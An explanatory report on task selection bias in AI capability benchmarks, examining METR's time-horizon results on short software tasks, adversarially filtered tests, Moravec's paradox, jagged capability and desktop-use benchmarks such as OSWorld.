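# Why AI models pass benchmark tasks that take people seconds yet fail other simple human tasks: selection bias in capability tests

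## The puzzle and the ideas needed to examine it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Benchmark results seem to conflict on tasks that people finish quickly. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete on their own, reported that the models of the time succeeded almost 100% of the time on software and reasoning tasks that took human experts less than four minutes. More than a year later, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a test from Google DeepMind given to newer models, included a picture of coffee mugs and a question about how many of the mugs at the front had no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies got it wrong.

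Such failures are now rare even on that test, where the strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single attempts, but they still need explaining. The contrast could come from the models, which may be strong at one kind of quick task and weak at another. It could also come from the test builders, who chose very different tasks.

### What a benchmark score describes

Each task or question in a benchmark is an item, and the score is usually the share of items on which the model succeeds. The score describes only those items, but readers nearly always want it to describe a wider range of tasks, called the target population, such as software work, vision, or whatever an ordinary person can do in a minute. METR's tasks lean heavily towards software, and in 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, warned against reading METR's result as a claim that AI can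 do most of what people do in an hour. Epoch AI doubted that METR's own researchers believed this, but some readers had interpreted the result that way.

Task selection bias is a systematic difference between a benchmark's items and the target population of tasks that shifts the score up or down. Suppose a model succeeds on 99% of quick text tasks and 80% of quick picture tasks, and the target population is half text and half pictures. The model's success rate across that population is 89.5%, but it will score about 99% on a benchmark made only of text tasks and about 80% on one made only of picture tasks. Each score is accurate for the kind of task tested. Adding more items of the same kind makes the score more precise but does not remove the bias.

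Kelly and colleagues kept a candidate question for their test only if at least one model in a panel of current models got it wrong at least once in four tries, a method usually called adversarial filtering. They acknowledge the resulting bias, describing the test as a set of elementary tasks selected to expose blind spots rather than a uniform sample of what people ask every day.

How easy a task is for people also has to be measured. The human baseline is the success rate or completion time of people on the same items, and it depends on who the people are and what they may use. Kelly and colleagues had four people attempt each original question with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. On the questions in the final test, those people were right 90.8% of the time and typically needed about a minute. But the researchers had already removed every question that fewer than three of the four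 people solved, along with others that were ambiguous or faulty. Across all the candidate questions, human accuracy was 80.3%. Separate filters therefore favoured questions that models miss and questions that people get right.

METR's human figures have a different weakness. Epoch AI noted that METR's testers succeeded on nearly all the four-second tasks but only about half the hour-long ones. Many of the failures had little to do with difficulty. Testers lacked the expertise, got bored, or gave up early because the pay scheme rewarded moving on to the next task.

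For each model, METR fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of completing a task from the time the task takes a person. The model's time horizon is the human completion time at which the predicted chance of success equals a chosen level, usually 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model in early 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about an hour.

The choice of success rate matters a great deal. At 80% the horizon dropped from an hour to about 15 minutes. Epoch AI pointed out that this step multiplies the odds of success by four (from 1 to 1, to 4 to 1) and divides the time by four. As a rough rule for that model, then:

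odds of success ≈ 60 minutes ÷ human completion time

A four-minute task has odds of success of 15 to 1, or about 94%. A task with a 99% success rate is about 36 seconds long. Epoch AI also put the 99% horizon below a minute, but relayed METR's caution that there was too little good data at such high success rates for a reliable estimate. The gap between "almost 100%" and "99%" is only a few percentage points, but on this curve it separates tasks of several minutes from tasks of half a minute.

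### A duration is not a kind of skill

A seconds-long task is one that a competent person finishes in under a minute. Such tasks can require very different abilities. Choosing a file name takes a few seconds and requires some knowledge of words and conventions. Reading annoyance in a colleague's face and catching a cup as it slides off a table both take less time. Both require vision, but reading the face also requires some sense of how people behave, while catching the cup requires controlling a hand within a fraction of a second.

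Within one field, the time a task takes people can still be a good guide to its difficulty for a model. METR found that human completion time strongly predicted whether models would succeed on its tasks, which makes sense if longer tasks have more steps at which to go wrong. But a time horizon measured in one field can mislead when applied to another. Epoch AI cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that applies the same kind of analysis to chess. It gives computers of the early 1990s time horizons of hours or days, although a chess program of 1992 could not do a day's office work. As Epoch AI concedes, the calculation relies on a speculative conversion from chess ratings to time.

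### From Moravec's paradox to the "one-second AGI"

The effort a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines, a mismatch known as Moravec's paradox. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

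*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) gives the fullest short statement of the case. By 1965, programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s, laboratories attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed. The gap remained two decades later. Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but the only robots that could find and move the pieces were complicated and unreliable.

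Moravec attributed the gap to evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the human brain are efficiently organised for both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are not very good at it. They overlook the older skills because everyone has them. Moravec estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic but a million times less capable at perception and controlling movement.

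If that is right, we can't tell from a short completion time alone whether a task is simple, like adding two small numbers, or very hard but quick for people because they have a great deal of specialised machinery for it.

A quarter of a century later, Andrew Ng, then head of AI at the Chinese internet company Baidu, offered executives a rule that seems to contradict Moravec. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, Ng (2016) wrote that AI can probably take over, now or soon, any mental task that takes an ordinary person less than a second of thought. His examples were spotting suspicious behaviour on security video, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts online. The first two are visual tasks, a kind that Moravec had called hard. Deep learning, which trains layered networks on very large sets of examples, had since made such tasks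 easier for computers. Erdil (2024) notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but software did not match people at outlining each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

Ng's rule has conditions that are easy to omit when quoting it. It covers only mental tasks, so it doesn't apply to catching the cup. It also assumes there are labelled examples to learn from, which for a photo tagger meant tens to hundreds of thousands of pictures. Ng added that one-second tasks are often part of a larger process, and someone still has to work out how the parts connect.

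*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) includes time in its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. A system is a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each. A one-second AGI would have to beat experts at answering quick trivia questions, recognising objects in images, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and applying basic intuitions about physics, such as what happens when someone pushes a string. A one-minute AGI would also have to answer questions about short videos and do simple computer jobs like blurring an image. Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were already one-second AGIs and close to one-minute AGIs.

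This claim is more careful than one about everything a person can do quickly. It covers only cognitive tasks, and Ngo expected the best people to stay ahead of robots at typical manual labour through 2025. Because it is about "most" tasks, one miscounted row of mugs doesn't refute it. But without a target population of tasks, there is no way to count a majority, and two people could judge the same model by different lists of one-second tasks and reach opposite verdicts.

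Moravec's paradox has a similar weakness. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested it, and that it really describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on. Such selection could produce the pattern. In a hypothetical set of 400 tasks, 100 are easy for both people and machines, 100 are hard for both, 100 are easy only for people and 100 are easy only for machines. Across all 400, a task's difficulty for people does not predict its difficulty for machines. But if researchers lose interest in the tasks that are easy for both, because they are solved, and in those that are hard for both, because they look hopeless, then every remaining task that is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. Erdil makes a more modest claim than the popular version of the paradox, that difficulty for people is at best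 weakly correlated with difficulty for AI.

Some recent data do show a reversal. Across 19 question categories, Kelly and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest categories for people and the hardest for models, as Moravec would have predicted. However, the researchers wrote all these questions to make models fail, so we can't use the correlation to answer Narayanan's objection about tasks in general.

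### Jagged capability

This unevenness is now called "jagged", a term that goes back to a 2023 field experiment with management consultants by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and others. They described a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that AI does some tasks easily but can't do others that seem about as difficult. In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote of "jagged intelligence". His example, recorded in a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, was that leading models of the day could solve complex mathematical problems yet give the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger.

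Later definitions of jaggedness are more exact. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes it as uneven performance across a space of tasks, with areas of high competence and areas of high error. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) defines it as strong performance combined with failures on particular inputs. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) notes that researchers have also applied the word to cases where a larger model does worse than a smaller one, or where more reasoning lowers accuracy. This report calls a capability jagged when a model's success varies sharply between tasks that people find similarly easy.

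Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small language model from scratch on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The model failed on only two of 3,000 new random boards. Bhatia then gave it a board one move from the solution. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it should have stopped. The model made these errors with high confidence, giving its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

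The training data caused the problem. Random boards are nearly always well scrambled, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of being solved. The first test missed the problem because a sample of 3,000 random boards has roughly a one in a thousand chance of containing even one such easy board. Like the training data, the test had too few easy boards to reveal the failure, so Bhatia would have kept getting 99.9% by repeating it with fresh random boards.

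This toy model only slides tiles, so it is no evidence about how often commercial models fail, but it helps separate two claims that are often confused. The first is that the model's ability is uneven, since it is near perfect on scrambled boards and fails on the easiest ones. The second is that the test sampled those boards selectively. A test made only of one-move boards would have been just as selective, and the model would have scored zero. Which score is misleading depends on the target population. The 99.9% score is accurate for random boards but badly wrong for the boards a person might use to check whether the model understands the game.

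The 15 puzzle has a known set of about ten trillion boards, but nobody has a complete list of the things people do in under a minute, so the two claims need separate evidence for real models. If models' abilities are uneven, a model's success will still differ widely between kinds of quick task when nobody has picked the items for being easy or hard for models. If selective sampling contributes to the gap, the gap will shrink, or even reverse, when someone draws the items differently from the same population.

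## METR's short software tasks: how a near-perfect score is produced

The claim that models succeed almost 100% of the time on tasks of under four minutes comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary of a longer paper. Most of the evidence for it comes from 66 items called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), each a single step of software work that takes a person one to 30 seconds. METR wrote them to measure models much weaker than those of 2025, which explains much of the score.

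### A test for GPT-2 and GPT-3

METR first tested nine models from 2023 and 2024 on two existing sets of longer tasks, as described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). HCAST, which covers software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning, supplied 97 tasks that take a person from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems that take about eight hours each.

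An early version of METR's graph covered so few models over so short a period that the trend was very uncertain. Megan Kinniment of METR wrote in a comment on abstractapplic's post *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025) that extending the trend by 12 months gave a time horizon of anywhere from 30 minutes to two years.

Including older models would have extended the record further back in time, but they failed all or nearly all of these tasks, and METR could not fit a success curve to a model that never succeeds. It needed tasks easy enough for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to get some of them right. METR added the 66 SWAA items for this purpose, bringing the suite to 170 tasks. The table gives average success rates for some of the models.

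| Model | SWAA (1 to 30 seconds) | HCAST (1 minute to 30 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | not run, counted as 0% |
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 98% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 30% |
| o1 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 58% |
| o3 | no score reported | 65% |

SWAA clearly separates the three oldest models and then reaches its ceiling. GPT-3.5 got 95% of the short SWAA items right but completed only 1% of the HCAST tasks. Between GPT-3.5 and o1, the SWAA score rose by five points and the HCAST score by 53. A near-perfect SWAA score therefore does little to distinguish a 2025 model from GPT-3.5. METR reported no SWAA score for o3, the strongest model in the paper.

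Guessing can inflate even the low scores, because some of the items are multiple-choice questions with a 25% chance of a lucky guess. On a test made up entirely of such questions, a model that knew one answer in five and guessed the rest would also score 40%.

### How METR wrote and timed the items

Three of the five families of items are multiple-choice questions about common decisions: which file has a certain property or is worth reading (file selection), which team at a company should look into an alert (alert triage), and which action to take in response to a request (request routing). The other two are fill-in-the-blank questions, where the answer is either a single missing word of code or the result of simple arithmetic.

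In one published example, the task is to choose which of four files is most likely to contain a password: credentials.txt, installation_notes.txt, main.py or launcher_win.exe. It can be answered from the names alone, because "credentials" is a common word for login details, and language models learn associations like that from ordinary text. Another example, which takes a person about three seconds, is to pick out the shell script (a file of commands for the computer) from run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md.

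METR's usual method of timing people adds a few seconds to tens of seconds, more than a two-second task itself takes. For SWAA, METR employees with relevant expertise instead used a purpose-built web app. The clock started after they had read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer, so it covered only reading the question and answering it. They had one try at each multiple-choice question, to discourage guessing, but could retry the others until they answered correctly or decided to skip.

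METR collected four attempts at each multiple-choice item and three at each of the others. It recorded the length of each item as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average that gives less weight to unusually slow attempts. The employees succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, or about 95%.

### Selection before any model took the test

To guard against bias, METR wrote all the items without running any model on them and developed the prompt on a separate set of practice tasks. It therefore could not have kept or dropped items based on whether models passed them.

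METR removed five of the original 71 items because more than one person got them wrong. The rule is sensible, since a question that several experts miss may have a bad answer key. But it also tends to remove questions with debatable answers, and models might have missed some of those too. The effect on the score can't be large, because a model that got all 66 remaining items right and all five discarded ones wrong would have scored 93% on the original 71.

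The choice of subject matters more, and blinding the authors to results does not correct for it. Every SWAA item is text with one checkable answer, and the set covers only software work and simple arithmetic. Kwa and colleagues say that, similarly, most of the longer HCAST tasks need no vision because current models are relatively better at text. No task in the suite requires a mouse. This is selection by what models are good at, although it applies to whole kinds of task rather than individual items.

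METR also designed the short items to leave out context. A developer looking for a password would first have to realise that the job needed one, and then find the right folder. The SWAA item starts after both steps, with four file names on the screen.

Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, acknowledged in the discussion under abstractapplic's post that Claude had written many of the questions. A language model can produce questions that language models find easy, even without access to the test results. It is hard to tell how much this raised the scores, because METR has not published the questions. Keeping them private does make it unlikely that later models have trained on them.

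### What lies under four minutes

METR's tasks of under four minutes are spread unevenly over that range. METR concentrated on items of 2 to 15 seconds when it built SWAA, and HCAST consists mainly of tasks longer than four minutes. The only tasks between 30 seconds and four minutes, which is seven eighths of the range on a linear scale, are a small number from HCAST. One of them, looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia, takes about a minute. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge the gap and say that it limits their ability to measure time horizons there.

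The tasks on either side of the gap also involve different kinds of work. On a SWAA item, the model only picks an answer or supplies a word, whereas on an HCAST task it works as an agent, sending commands to a computer and reading the results until it submits. Kwa and colleagues note that success rates jump between the two sets. A curve drawn across the gap combines results from both kinds of work, so it is a weak guide to how a model would do on a typical two-minute task.

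Even the times are not quite comparable, because the SWAA clock leaves out the general instructions, while the times for METR's longer tasks include reading instructions. METR reviewed recordings of 50 attempts at the longer tasks. On those lasting 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If the same holds at four minutes, a "four-minute" task may contain only one to three minutes of actual work.

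This evidence better supports the narrower claim that early-2025 models almost always succeeded on single-step text questions, mostly about software, that take a person up to 30 seconds, and that they also did well on a few somewhat longer tasks.

### What 66 items can show

Suppose a model gets all 66 items right. If its true failure rate on questions of this kind is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent questions is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that a perfect score leaves plausible:

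(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With 66 items, the limit is 3/66, or about 4.5%. A model that failed one in 25 such questions would still get a perfect score about 7% of the time.

METR ran each model about eight times on each of SWAA's 66 tasks, for a total of about 528 attempts per model. These attempts measure how reliably a model answers those 66 questions, but not how many other questions it would miss. On longer tasks, success can depend heavily on which task the model is given. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates with new results, reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and failed every time on another third. The outcome varied between attempts only on the remaining third.

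The 4.5% limit also assumes that the items are independent, which they probably are not. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family because results within a family are correlated. The evidence for any single family is even weaker. If the five families were of equal size, each would have about 13 items, and a perfect score on 13 items is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 20%.

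In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. The formula above gives the same number, since 3/300 is 1%. SWAA has 66 items for the whole range from one to 30 seconds. Adding 234 questions about file names and alerts would bring the total to 300, but it would lower the limit to 1% only for questions of that kind.

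Kwa added that the tasks must be realistic as well as diverse, or the sample could miss the type of task the model fails in actual use. The share of tasks that are broken or unfair must be well under 1%. If 2% had wrong answer keys, even a perfect model would score 98%, and METR would have to put every model's 99% horizon at zero. METR says the tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time.

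### How well human time tracks difficulty

Kwa and colleagues report an R² of 0.83 between human time and model success across the whole suite, which means that a straight line on a logarithmic time scale accounts for 83% of the variation in average success. One reader of METR's data found a much weaker relationship inside each set, with an R² of 0.48 for HCAST and 0.27 for SWAA. Another reader reran the numbers in the discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay on the same data, and got the same 0.48 for HCAST and 0.51 for HCAST and RE-Bench together, but did not check SWAA alone.

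One of the METR researchers behind SWAA replied that a shorter range of times gives a lower R². If every task took 47 minutes, human time could explain none of the differences between them. METR had added SWAA partly to widen the range. That is correct statistically, but widening the range also brought in a different kind of task. Some of the R² of 0.83 must come from the contrast between picking a file name and doing a day of machine learning research.

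METR's published averages give another reason not to make too much of the 0.27. Among the 13 models with SWAA scores, GPT-2 and GPT-3 account for about 86% of failures. The 0.27 therefore mostly reflects which items these two models, from 2019 and 2020, got wrong, and at least one of them was probably often guessing. Later models made too few mistakes on these items for human time, or anything else, to predict them.

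In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis reject human time as a scale. They praise the care that went into METR's tasks but call the combination of duration and accuracy arbitrary. Their example is counting the words in a passage, which takes a person longer simply because the passage is longer. They argue that one could put together two reasonable sets of counting and question-answering tasks, one averaging 30 seconds and the other 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half of each right. They also complain that the work had not been peer reviewed. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has since published it as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

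METR now excludes tasks that split easily into independent parts, such as searching a text of ten million words, because many people could work on them at once. This change addresses word counting but not the wider objection, and one of METR's experiments supports Marcus and Davis. The task was to find a fact in a folder of documents. When METR replaced the informative file and folder names with meaningless ones and made the request less specific, people needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%.

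The reason was a misleading clue. The original request mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for exactly those words, found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without the clue, it searched more widely. This is only one task, but it shows that a change can double the time a task takes people while making it easier for a model.

### The trend and the level

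METR's main answer to its critics is that the trend matters more than the level. METR calculated in March 2025 that if all its time horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, the predicted arrival of a given ability would move by only about two years. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each. Kwa made the same argument about the short items in the January note for METR, saying that the slope would change little whether GPT-2's time horizon was half a second or three seconds, as long as METR could estimate it.

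This is a reasonable defence of the forecast, but it does not support the claim about short tasks, which concerns the level of performance rather than the trend. In the discussion under abstractapplic's post, Kinniment ranked METR's results by how confident its researchers were in them. They were most confident that there was some exponential trend on their tasks, less confident in the exact doubling time, less again in the time horizons themselves, and least confident that any of it carried over to real software tasks. Applying "almost 100% under four minutes" to everything a person can do in four minutes is an even bigger extrapolation than applying the results to real software tasks.

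Some critics accept METR's trend but adjust its time horizons downward. The horizons at an 80% success rate are about five times shorter than those at 50%. Someone who already knows the project might also work ten times faster than the contractors METR timed. Together, these adjustments would shorten the horizons by a factor of 50, or 5.6 doublings. At METR's original doubling rate, that would push the forecast back by more than three years.

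Nathan Witkin also disputes the trend in *Against the METR graph*. He estimates that about a third of the HCAST tasks METR used have public solutions, which models may have memorised. METR recruited the contractors who supplied the human times largely through its employees' professional contacts, and only about three completed each task. It paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work, although it also offered bonuses for speed.

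Witkin responds to the defence based on the trend by arguing that such errors may vary with task length. Someone with the right expertise might finish an eight-hour task much faster, but could hardly save any time on a three-second one. Correcting for this would flatten the curve.

If Witkin's objection is right, the trend could be noticeably slower, but it would not disappear. Time horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings. In a small comparison, METR's own engineers fixed problems in their code 5 to 18 times faster than contractors did. If the long horizons were too long by a factor of five and the short ones were right, only 9.4 doublings would be left, and the doubling time would rise from seven months to nearly nine. With a factor of 18, it would be about 11 months.

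In a note for METR, Kwa likewise argues that errors linked to task length would not change the doubling time much, because the tasks range so widely in length. But Kwa also reports a colleague's concern that most of the longest tasks have no measured human time, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

Little of this applies to SWAA, where METR's own staff supplied the times and the questions are private, but an objection from Adam Scholl does. In *The "Length" of "Horizons"* (2025), he argues that AI benchmarks in general suffer from "benchmark bias". To score a task automatically, its designer has to know in advance exactly what counts as success, and such tasks tend to be easier than those where nobody yet knows what a solution would look like. AI companies can also train their models directly on anything a computer can check. When they do, the models get the most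 practice on the tasks that are easiest to measure, and benchmark scores will overstate what the models can do.

One of the METR paper's authors replied by citing its checks on more realistic tasks. METR had rated its longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment or unclear criteria for success. With each additional sign, the success rate fell about eight percentage points further below what the task's length would predict. But models improved at a similar pace on the messier half of the tasks and the tidier half. On tasks of under an hour, success rates in both halves rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025.

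Scholl considered these checks too narrow to settle the question. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 signs of messiness and none had more than eight, whereas METR thought that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. The checks also leave out SWAA, since METR rated only HCAST and RE-Bench for messiness. In a note for METR, Kwa came close to agreeing with Scholl about the level of the scores. Kwa wrote that to avoid overstating real-world performance at all, METR would have to build automatically graded tasks that are more realistic than the ones AI companies use for training, which is hard.

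### The suite in 2026

By 2026 METR's more pressing problem was with long tasks. In 2025 the leading models had time horizons of one to four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that the suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

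METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* describes adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31.

When METR changed the tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. This is task selection bias within a single benchmark, and it affected the trend as well as the estimates for individual models.

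In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models completed more of the suite. Correcting one mistake in the curve-fitting had just lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. A commenter in a 2026 discussion, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, suggests that the time horizon in its original form may eventually stop being worth maintaining, partly because most work that takes people 16 hours or more is not self-contained.

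The evidence on very short tasks did not grow in the same way. All 73 tasks added in January came from HCAST, whose shortest tasks take about a minute, and METR did not re-estimate any model from before 2023.

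## The same minute of human work in other fields: computer use, mathematics and driving

METR's near-perfect result on short tasks comes almost entirely from text questions about software, and a minute of human work is not equally hard for a model in every field. METR's July 2025 study *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared models' time horizons on science questions, mathematics, web browsing, desktop software, video and driving. Horizons of an hour or more were normal in some of these fields, but in others the leading models reached only a minute or two.

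### Where the human times came from

METR compared its own task suite with nine existing benchmarks and with records of Tesla cars driving themselves. The nine benchmarks had public scores for many leading models and some basis for estimating how long the tasks take people. Only some came with timings of real people. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) timed computer science students on every desktop task in *OSWorld*, but elsewhere METR often had to rely on estimates, some very rough.

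| Benchmark | What it tests | Human time METR used |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Desktop computer tasks | Students' times, lengthened to allow for their failures |
| WebArena | Tasks on websites | Times from public recordings of the tasks |
| GPQA Diamond | Expert-level science questions | Average of two experts' times |
| MATH | Contest mathematics | Thomas Kwa's own times on 28 problems, 24 of them solved |
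| Mock AIME | Practice papers for a US school mathematics contest | The 180 minutes allowed, divided among 15 questions |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | 8, 20 or 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | Estimates for an engineer who knows the code |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |
| RLBench | Simulated robot arm tasks | Length of the demonstrations |

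The mathematics figures depend heavily on one researcher's speed and judgement. If the problems take people twice as long as METR assumed, the time horizon doubles too. But errors of that size would not change the main finding, because the gaps between fields were far larger.

For OSWorld, METR also divided each time by 0.7236, the share of tasks that the students completed. Because some attempts fail, completing a task takes more than one attempt on average. The correction raises the median from 112 seconds to 155.

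### From a time horizon to a success rate

METR calculates the chance p that a model completes a task as follows:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and the slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, x is zero and p is 50%. Halving the task's length adds β to x, which multiplies the odds of success by e^β. The slope averages about 0.6 on METR's own suite, so each halving multiplies the odds by about 1.8.

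For a one-minute task, log₂ t is zero. If the model's horizon is 100 minutes, log₂ h is 6.64, x is 0.6 × 6.64 = 3.99, and p is 98%. If the horizon is two minutes, log₂ h is 1, x is 0.6, and p is 65%. The first model fails about one such task in 50 and the second about one in three, although the tasks take a person one minute in both cases.

The difference is starker at high success rates. For a 99% chance of success, a task has to be about 200 times shorter than the horizon. That limits tasks to about 30 seconds for a model with a 100-minute horizon and 0.6 seconds for one with a two-minute horizon.

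Even these figures may overstate what models can do, because models occasionally fail very easy tasks on which the curve predicts almost certain success. In a March 2026 analysis, METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better, but the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine hours because the best-fitting curve was much steeper without the few failures on these short tasks.

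Many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage score, which is not enough to calculate both the horizon and the slope. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and searched for the horizon at which the formula's average prediction matched the score. It also allowed for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. The method can be quite inaccurate when the horizon is far from the typical task length, but on METR's own suite its estimates were usually within 25% of the full calculation.

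### Results in 2025

The leading models of early 2025 had time horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, contest mathematics and programming, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. The horizon on METR's own software tasks was about 100 minutes, which was typical of these fields.

For visual computer use, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter and about two years behind, but growing at a similar rate. Models could often solve contest problems that take a good student ten minutes or more, yet they failed most desktop tasks that take two minutes.

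Driving needed a different calculation, because a drive has no final answer to check. METR counted an hour without a disengagement, where the human driver takes over from the system, as success on an hour-long task. Suppose disengagements happen at random, k minutes apart on average. The chance of driving t minutes without one is then:

P(no disengagement) = e^(−t/k)

This reaches 50% when t = k × ln 2, or about 0.69k. A car that averages 100 minutes between disengagements has a 50% horizon of 69 minutes and a 99% chance of driving any given minute without a disengagement. That would be an excellent score on a benchmark of one-minute tasks, but it is far too low for a car with nobody at the wheel.

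Tesla's horizon was doubling only about every 20 months. The data came from surveys and tracking apps, and drivers may have used the system mainly in conditions they knew it could handle. METR thought Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo had not published the figures METR needed. The slow rate comes from one company's product, so it may not hold for self-driving in general.

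### OSWorld: short chores on a real desktop

OSWorld consists of 369 tasks on Ubuntu Linux, using ordinary programs for browsing, email, documents, spreadsheets and image editing. The tasks include removing all the highlighting from a document, centring a title, deleting a shopping site's cookies and extracting the subtitles from a video. Just over a quarter involve more than one program, and 30 are impossible, in which case the correct response is to say that the task can't be done. The model receives a screenshot, a text description of the screen, or both, and replies with mouse and keyboard commands. A script then checks the final state of the computer.

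Xie and colleagues drew most of the tasks from tutorials, help forums and similar sources, favouring popular and useful ones. None of their stated criteria concerned whether models passed or failed. The sources still introduce a bias, since people rarely write tutorials about things everyone does without thinking.

The students who supplied the human baseline had basic computer skills but had not used the software before. They completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of about 112 seconds. The best model in 2024 completed 12.24%.

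More than a quarter of the OSWorld tasks took people under a minute. The students completed 85% of these, while GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, completed 17%. GPT-4 scored 98% on METR's short SWAA questions, which need only one answer, whereas an OSWorld task usually needs a series of correct actions. But nobody filtered either set by model results, so most of the gap must come from the kind of work.

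GPT-4o's performance was uneven within OSWorld too. Given both the screenshot and the text description, it completed 42% of the operating system tasks, many of which a typed command can solve, but only 6% of the office tasks. The students' success rate stayed between 70% and 75% in every category of software.

Xie and colleagues examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. The model would describe a sensible plan and then miss the button. One bad click often led to repeated attempts, or opened a window the model could not close. Moving or shrinking a window, or cluttering the screen with other programs, also cut the success rate by 60% or more on 28 tasks where the models had done relatively well.

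METR cited the figure on clicks as a possible reason for the short horizons of 2025, but the figure comes from the much weaker systems of 2024. METR also doubted that clicking was the whole explanation, because horizons were about as short on WebArena, where models could read a web page's text and structure directly.

By spring 2025 the best OSWorld score had risen to 42.5%, according to Epoch AI. If every task took the corrected median of 155 seconds, the formula would give a horizon of about 1.8 minutes for that score.

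### Models pass the human baseline

*Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (XLANG Lab, July 2025) described more than 300 fixes to the OSWorld benchmark by the research group that maintains it. Some websites had changed or had started to block automated visitors, some instructions had several reasonable readings, and some grading scripts rejected correct work. One task asked for double spacing in two paragraphs, and the repaired version accepts the result whether or not the blank line between them is also double-spaced. The best system at the time scored 60.76% on the repaired test.

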